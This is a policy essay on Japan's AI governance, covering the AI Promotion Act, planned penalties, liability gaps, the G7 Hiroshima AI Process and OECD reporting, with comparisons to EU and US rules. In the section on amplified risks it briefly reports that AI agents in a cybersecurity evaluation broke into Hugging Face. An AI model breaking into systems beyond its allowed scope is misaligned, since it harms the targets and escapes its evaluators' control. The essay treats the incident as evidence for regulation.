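Some companies did not cooperate when the government investigated under Article 16 of the Act, 日本時事新聞 reports from a working group outline of 18 November 2026 that doesn't name them. Habuka had feared something close to this, because the law had no penalty for refusing. Article 16 is also written for cases where someone's rights have already been infringed, and a member of the group questioned whether officials could use it to demand reports when harm was only likely, according to 日本時事新聞.

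The group proposes a narrow set of binding rules for providers of models that could play a central part in serious harm, such as cyberattacks, terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, or major disruption caused by a model behaving unexpectedly. These providers would have to take safety measures and report serious harm. The rules would also cover foreign providers if enough people in Japan used their services. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover most AI.

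Jiji Press (2026) reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* that a government panel outlined a bill on 27 November and that the government intends to submit it to parliament. Under the bill, a company could be punished if it neglected safety and then ignored a request for information or an instruction to fix the problem, but not for the neglect alone.

Companies gave the working group conflicting advice. Anthropic's Japanese arm called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported clear rules for developers of the most advanced models. Google warned against a rigid approach and opposed duties that apply before a product's release. SB Intuitions, SoftBank's AI developer, worried that domestic companies would bear most of the burden if the rules didn't reach foreign ones.

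The government is proposing penalties partly because asking companies for information did not always work, although Habuka can fairly say that amending the law is the last step of his cycle.

### The case for promotion, and its limits

Defenders of the Act point first to Japan's low use of AI. In a 2024 survey that the Cabinet Office cites, 26.7% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 68.8% in the United States. Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo argue in a review that Japan's urgent problem is what it loses by not using AI, according to KeAi Publishing's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it* (2026).

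They also explain why voluntary rules can be effective in Japan. Ministries have long steered companies through non-binding advice and work closely with organised business, and companies care about compliance and their reputations. The study group had added that Japanese companies are so careful to obey the law that a new regulation could deter them from useful projects.

Since the Act passed, personal use of generative AI has risen sharply and trials within companies have approached international levels. But the Act may not have caused this, because AI was improving and spreading in other countries too.

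Wang and Yokoyama also acknowledge that smaller companies still lag behind large ones in using AI, because they lack the money, technical staff and managerial authority to rebuild their systems. They add that voluntary compliance gives weak protection against rare disasters. They also worry that a law designed to promote AI could make later regulation harder, though the November bill suggests this obstacle is not very large.

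Critics can also point to public opinion. In a survey of 17 countries cited by the study group, only 13% of Japanese respondents thought current laws made AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country, and 77% wanted regulation. Critics can say that binding rules would build trust and so increase use, and defenders can reply that better testing and guidance would do the same at less cost, but the survey doesn't settle which of them is right.

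### Does AI mostly amplify old risks?

Habuka's case for relying on existing laws depends on his claim that AI mostly amplifies existing risks. The study group found plenty of support for this. In Japan, people have used AI to put celebrities' faces into sexual videos, write a computer virus and invent women to defraud victims, and existing criminal law covers all three. The group also matched a long list of other AI risks to the laws that apply. The only listed risk for which it found no law was people losing control of an artificial general intelligence.

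In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident made loss of control look less remote. In August, METR, an independent evaluator, published an investigation of the break-in.

Habuka is right to the extent that breaking into a computer system is an old kind of harm and Japan already has a law against unauthorised access. But criminal law normally requires a person who intended the act, and AI agents carried out this attack. The attack also began during a test, before any bank or hospital had deployed the agents, so a sector regulator would have had little reason to be watching.

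Amplification can itself be a problem. The working group wants new rules for unknown risks and for harm on a scale Japan hasn't seen before. Habuka's claim works well for lending or hiring, where existing laws address the right people and harms, but it is a poor reason to leave the most capable models to those laws.

### Who pays when AI causes harm

Habuka also argues that regulators can enforce existing laws whether or not AI is involved. That is true when a company breaks a privacy or safety rule, but compensating victims is harder, as he himself explained in 2023. A victim normally has to prove that someone was negligent, which is difficult with AI because its output is unpredictable and the cause of that output is hard to trace.

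The Product Liability Act makes a victim's case easier to prove, but it covers only tangible objects. If faulty AI causes a robot to hit someone, the victim may be able to use the Act because the robot is a physical product. If the same kind of software runs online and causes a loss, the victim has to prove negligence.

AI agents make this gap more important. It is unclear whether the user, the service provider or the developer is responsible when an agent buys the wrong thing or fails to cancel a hotel booking, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026). The Digital Agency's new panel of 12 experts on the question hopes to report as early as June 2027. Akihisa Shiozaki, the state minister for digital transformation, told the panel he wanted a system without a "vacuum of responsibility". Strict liability would be one way to assign that responsibility.

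For now, companies can settle much of this between themselves by contract, with help from METI's checklist. But a consumer whose AI agent has booked the wrong hotel usually had no say in the contract's terms.

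## Connecting Japan's rules with those of the G7, the EU and the United States

Habuka wants national AI rules to be interoperable, meaning that they can differ but work done to comply with one country's rules also counts towards complying with another's. Without interoperability, a developer selling in Tokyo, Brussels and Washington may have to assess and document the same system three times. He doesn't want every country to adopt Japan's approach, or any other single AI law. He thinks countries regulate AI differently partly because their cultures and legal traditions differ, and in October 2025 he wrote that neither the European nor the Japanese approach is inherently more correct.

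### The ladder he proposed in 2023

In *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation*, which CSIS published in February 2023 as Japan prepared to chair the G7, Habuka divided its members into two groups. France, Germany and Italy, through the EU's AI Act, and Canada, through its own bill, wanted binding rules for high-risk AI in every field, with significant sanctions. Japan and the United Kingdom preferred guidance, with binding rules only in some sectors. The United States was then in the second group, but Habuka thought it might move towards the first if Congress adopted the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in 2022, or something similar.

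He found common ground between the camps despite their different legal instruments. Both drew on the OECD's AI principles and wanted companies to inform the people concerned, assess the impact of risky systems and keep records. Neither had settled the details, such as how to explain an algorithm in plain language or evaluate a risk that is hard to quantify. Companies everywhere would therefore be working on the same questions, and Habuka proposed that governments cooperate in three steps, each harder than the last.

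1. Share AI incidents and good practice, so that policymakers respond to harms that have happened and remedies that have worked.
2. Turn the good practice into international standards. These would clarify the law in countries with binding rules, and elsewhere give courts and the public a basis for judging a company.
3. Recognise each other's certificates and assessments. A company could then use a security certificate or privacy impact assessment from one country in another.

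Only the third step would spare companies the duplicated work. Voluntary governance becomes a handicap at that step, because a foreign regulator has little reason to accept an assessment that nobody has checked.

### What "risk-based" means

The G7's leaders met in Hiroshima that May, shortly after a meeting of their digital ministers. Habuka pointed out in CSIS's *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, published in June, that neither meeting's statement was an attempt to harmonise national policies. He also noticed that the governments worried more about harmful content, such as disinformation, than about AI being unpredictable or hard to explain.

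The G7 members did agree that AI rules should be "risk-based", but Habuka warned that the term means different things in different countries. The EU puts systems into risk classes according to their purpose and who uses them, so two systems with the same purpose could belong to the same class even if one is far more reliable. Under the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards agency, a company assesses each system by how likely it is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. Habuka suspected that the term's shared meaning was little more than the general principle that regulation should be necessary and proportionate.

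He was also cautious about standards. Engineers can agree on how to measure a system's accuracy, but fairness depends on continuing discussion with the people affected. Companies that follow the standards may still face inconsistent demands unless each country connects them to its own regulation and liability law.

### The Hiroshima AI Process

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process at the May summit, and its digital ministers endorsed the main package on 1 December 2023. Habuka and David Socol de la Osa, a legal scholar at Hitotsubashi University, analysed it in CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance* (2024). The package has four elements:

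- an OECD report on the opportunities and risks of generative AI
- 12 guiding principles for everyone who develops, provides or uses advanced AI
- an 11-point voluntary code for organisations that develop it, the Hiroshima Code of Conduct
- joint projects, for example on labelling AI-generated content

The code sets out 11 of the 12 principles in more detail, omitting the one on using advanced AI responsibly. Habuka and Socol de la Osa divide the code's points into three groups.

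- **Risk management and governance (six points).** Developers should test systems throughout their life, watch for weaknesses and misuse after release, and publish their risk policies. They should also invest in security, help users recognise AI-generated content, and protect personal data and intellectual property.
- **Stakeholder engagement (two points).** They should report publicly on what their systems can and can't do, and share information about risks and incidents with other companies, governments and researchers.
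- **Ethical and societal considerations (three points).** They should give priority to safety research, apply AI to problems such as climate change and health, and help to develop technical standards.

By May 2024, 49 countries and regions had joined a "Friends Group" that supports the process.

### Habuka and Socol de la Osa's case for the code

They argue that the code can connect national systems in two ways. First, companies can use it as common guidance, by following it as good practice or in expectation of later regulation, writing it into contracts, or citing it in liability cases. Second, governments can refer to it in their own laws or copy its content. Comparing the code with official documents from Canada, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, they found that the main elements overlapped considerably.

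The overlap is real, but a text as general as this one will match almost any sensible policy. Habuka and Socol de la Osa concede the underlying problem, saying that the code is too unspecific to guide companies effectively. It doesn't even establish which systems count as "advanced". They wanted the G7 to write a second version with:

- a shared vocabulary, and criteria for identifying advanced systems
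- a list of typical risks, and categories based on potential harm
- a standard format for transparency reports
- a common format for reporting incidents
- certification and registration of high-risk advanced systems, with checks before and after release
- regular audits that follow a common process
- redress for people harmed by AI, including cheap and fast dispute resolution and perhaps a lighter burden of proof for victims

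They also suggested extending the code to companies that deploy AI and adding safeguards on governments' own use of AI. Much of this is closer to EU law than to Japan's guidelines. Microsoft, one of the companies the code is meant for, helped fund the CSIS report, but certification, audits and a lighter burden of proof would hardly benefit the company.

### Who reports, and what readers learn

In March 2024 the G7 committed to monitoring how organisations apply the code and asked the OECD to find a way to do so, according to the UK government (2024). The OECD launched its reporting framework on 7 February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* reports that thirteen companies promised to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They answer questions on seven themes, and the OECD publishes the answers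 without verifying them.

By 19 November 2026 the OECD had listed 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had reported again, but Amazon, SoftBank and Preferred Networks were among the nine that had not. The list includes a Korean preparatory school and the Paris transport operator, but no reports from Meta, xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer in either year. No French organisations reported in 2025 and ten did in 2026, when France chaired the G7, so encouragement from a host government may matter a good deal.

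In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on the quality of the reports. They read the first 24, surveyed 110 people and interviewed others. They found that writing a report could help a company clarify responsibilities and find gaps in its procedures, but that outsiders learned less. Some companies described a particular model and others their general policies, so the reports were hard to compare. Most companies didn't distinguish what they were already doing from what they planned. They described safety tests but rarely gave results, such as error rates. Some of the developers under the closest public scrutiny gave vague answers or just linked to their own documents, though they had the staff to answer fully.

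The OECD revised the framework in May 2026, and several questions now combine tick boxes with written answers. This makes comparison easier, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (2026). For example, 26 of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September build or deploy AI agents. Of these, 20 describe specific ways of identifying the risks, but only eight say they assess the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach, as well as the model, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). These figures are more useful than loose descriptions, but they still depend on what organisations choose to report.

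So Habuka and Socol de la Osa got something close to the standard report they wanted, but not certification, since the OECD states that taking part doesn't certify compliance with the code. None of the seven themes deals specifically with redress for victims either.

### Whether national laws took up the code

In February 2025, Habuka and Socol de la Osa published an updated version of their argument, *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, this time declaring no funding. Several of the opportunities they described had already passed. They hoped that Canada's AI bill would make the code's principles enforceable, but the bill had died in January, when the parliamentary session ended. President Trump had repealed the American executive order on AI, and Japan's government had dropped the idea of a law on foundation models.

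Japan wrote the Hiroshima principles into its AI Guidelines for Business. This is the clearest case of a government adopting the principles, but Japan also chaired the G7 when its members drafted them.

Habuka and Socol de la Osa put their hopes for the EU in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that contributed to the code, says the European Commission approved it just before the AI Act's rules for such models took effect on 2 August 2025. Companies may comply in other ways, but interface, a European think tank, describes the code as more or less a manual for obeying the Act.

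The European code and the Hiroshima framework overlap. In June 2026 the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation, compared the revised Hiroshima questions with the AI Act and its code of practice. It found that 80% of the questions cover the same subjects as EU rules, and that 58% of those, or about 46% of all the questions, align strongly or partly, according to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (2026). The comparison doesn't show whether the European drafters borrowed anything from Hiroshima. More than 1,000 people contributed to the European code, and both texts could easily have drawn on the same ideas about good practice.

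A company can reuse evidence it prepared for the EU in a Hiroshima report, but a Hiroshima report is less help in meeting EU rules. The OECD warns that reporting doesn't amount to compliance with any other framework. Governments are sharing practice, the first step in Habuka's sequence, and working on standards. The Hiroshima process has not yet brought them to the third step, recognising each other's assessments.

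Two supporters, Callegari and Alaamer, see a different benefit. They argue in *Diverging paths to AI governance* that countries without institutions for AI can align with the shared principles before they regulate. Both work for the World Economic Forum, which has long promoted agile governance.

### The United States and the export of values

By March 2025 Habuka was describing three models instead of two camps: a market-led United States, a rule-making EU, and Japan between them. The United States and Britain had just declined to sign the joint statement at the Paris AI summit. Habuka told CSIS that this didn't undermine the broader trend towards harmonisation, because every country still had rules that couldn't keep up with technology.

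In October, Habuka wrote that Japan and the United States both preferred to regulate AI by sector, but that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made technological dominance an explicit goal. The administration wanted NIST to remove references to diversity and climate change from its risk framework, and government agencies to buy AI that pursues "objective truth". It planned to promote these standards to allies along with American AI exports. Habuka called this an export of values, whereas Japan accepted that countries' values differ and tried to make their systems work together.

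The contrast is oversimplified, because the G7 also promotes values, though by persuasion. It built the Hiroshima process on democracy and human rights, and in 2024 Habuka and Socol de la Osa asked how the process could spread those principles to countries with different political systems. Japanese politicians also care about the content of models' output. Members of parliament raised a report that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, had generated text describing the Japanese-administered Senkaku Islands as Chinese territory. According to Habuka, Prime Minister Ishiba replied that the government would legislate so that it could issue guidance first and take stricter measures if necessary.

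### Software that ranks job applicants

Habuka compares Japan's approach with the EU's mainly by what allows a regulator to act. For example, a company might sell software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates, and an employer might interview only the top 20.

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses. A vendor of software that ranks job applicants must therefore run a risk management system, keep technical documents, control quality and design the software so that people can oversee it. If the vendor skips risk management, European authorities can act even if the rankings are fair, which Habuka calls enforcement triggered by a failure of process.

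In Japan, the same steps are voluntary guidance, and enforcement depends on whether the outcome is harmful. A vendor that ignores the steps breaks no AI rule if the rankings are fair. If the software pushes women down the list, the employer may violate Japan's ban on sex discrimination in recruitment, which applies whether or not the employer uses AI.

Japan's approach spares careful vendors paperwork that may not make anyone safer. But a rejected applicant doesn't know that software ranked her, or how it ranked other women, so she may never complain. The records required in the EU give an inspector something to examine before anyone has proved discrimination, although a vendor can keep thorough records of a biased system.

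Habuka lists inferring people's emotions among the high-risk uses under the EU's AI Act, alongside evaluating staff and scoring borrowers. But Article 5 of the Act bans using AI to infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidance applies the ban to recruitment. If hiring software judged candidates' feelings from their faces in a video interview, more paperwork wouldn't make it legal.

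When Habuka made his comparison, European authorities could not yet punish a vendor for skipping these steps. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, but the high-risk duties in this example were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

Japan also has some rules that apply before any harm occurs. In his February 2023 CSIS paper, Habuka noted that firms using algorithms for high-speed trading must register with the government, manage their risks and keep records. Japanese privacy law also generally requires consent before a company passes personal data to another company. Lawmakers regulate companies' processes where they think the risk justifies it, and they have not done so for hiring software.

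The same difference appears in the debate on driverless cars. According to *Can Japan teach Europe how to balance AI development with democratic values?*, a podcast with Habuka by the European think tank ECDPM, Japanese experts argue that regulators should stop expecting perfect safety. If driverless cars cut annual road deaths from 2,500 to 250, banning them because they still kill some people would lead to far more deaths than allowing them. The argument is persuasive for road deaths, which officials count, but it is harder to apply to hiring software because nobody counts the people it has unfairly rejected.

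### Does culture explain the difference?

Habuka suggests that different views of AI underlie the contrast. He writes that Europeans see AI strictly as a tool and so consider it risky to let AI evaluate people, while Japan is more open to a "horizontal relationship" between humans and machines. He takes the EU's requirement of human oversight, and the lack of a similar general duty in Japan, as a sign of this difference.

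Surveys of Japanese opinion offer little support for Habuka's argument. In the 17-country survey that Japan's AI Policy Study Group cited, most Japanese respondents wanted AI regulation. People can be fond of robots and still object to employers using software to decide who gets a job interview. A proper test would be to ask Japanese and European job applicants how they feel about that practice.

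National policies don't fit the cultural explanation well either. In 2023 Habuka grouped Britain and the United States with Japan, though neither has Japan's animist tradition. Japan's government also moved towards binding rules for advanced models in 2024, away from them in 2025 and back towards them in 2026, much faster than cultures change. Human-centred AI is one of the principles in Japan's guidelines, and in 2024 Habuka and Socol de la Osa suggested that the Hiroshima code promote effective oversight of high-risk systems. Culture may influence how comfortable people are with AI, but party politics, pressure from allies and business habits explain the legal differences better.

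### Is a voluntary code too weak?

Critics of voluntary codes can point to the companies missing from the OECD's list. A developer with poor safety practices can choose not to report, and one that does report can leave out whatever looks bad. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped to develop the framework had submitted a report, so it is hard to expect much from companies that never wanted the code.

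Habuka and Socol de la Osa accept that soft law does not guarantee compliance, but they argue that a voluntary code can still have consequences by influencing contracts, court cases and later legislation. Habuka also thinks that Japanese companies take official guidance seriously. He told CSIS that people sometimes worry these companies are "too compliant", and that many of them had been looking for good guidance before deciding whether to use AI.

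This is a good argument for guidelines in Japan, but a much weaker one for an international code, because many of the most important developers are American. At the same event his interviewer, Gregory Allen, said that when the US government encourages companies to do something, they often ask where the money is, and don't do it if there is none.

Governments could make reporting matter more without passing a general AI law. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments take good reports into account when buying AI or funding projects. Habuka has suggested that Japan could use the Hiroshima reporting framework when it investigates advanced models under the AI Promotion Act. Officials could then compare a company's public answers with their own findings, which the OECD doesn't do.
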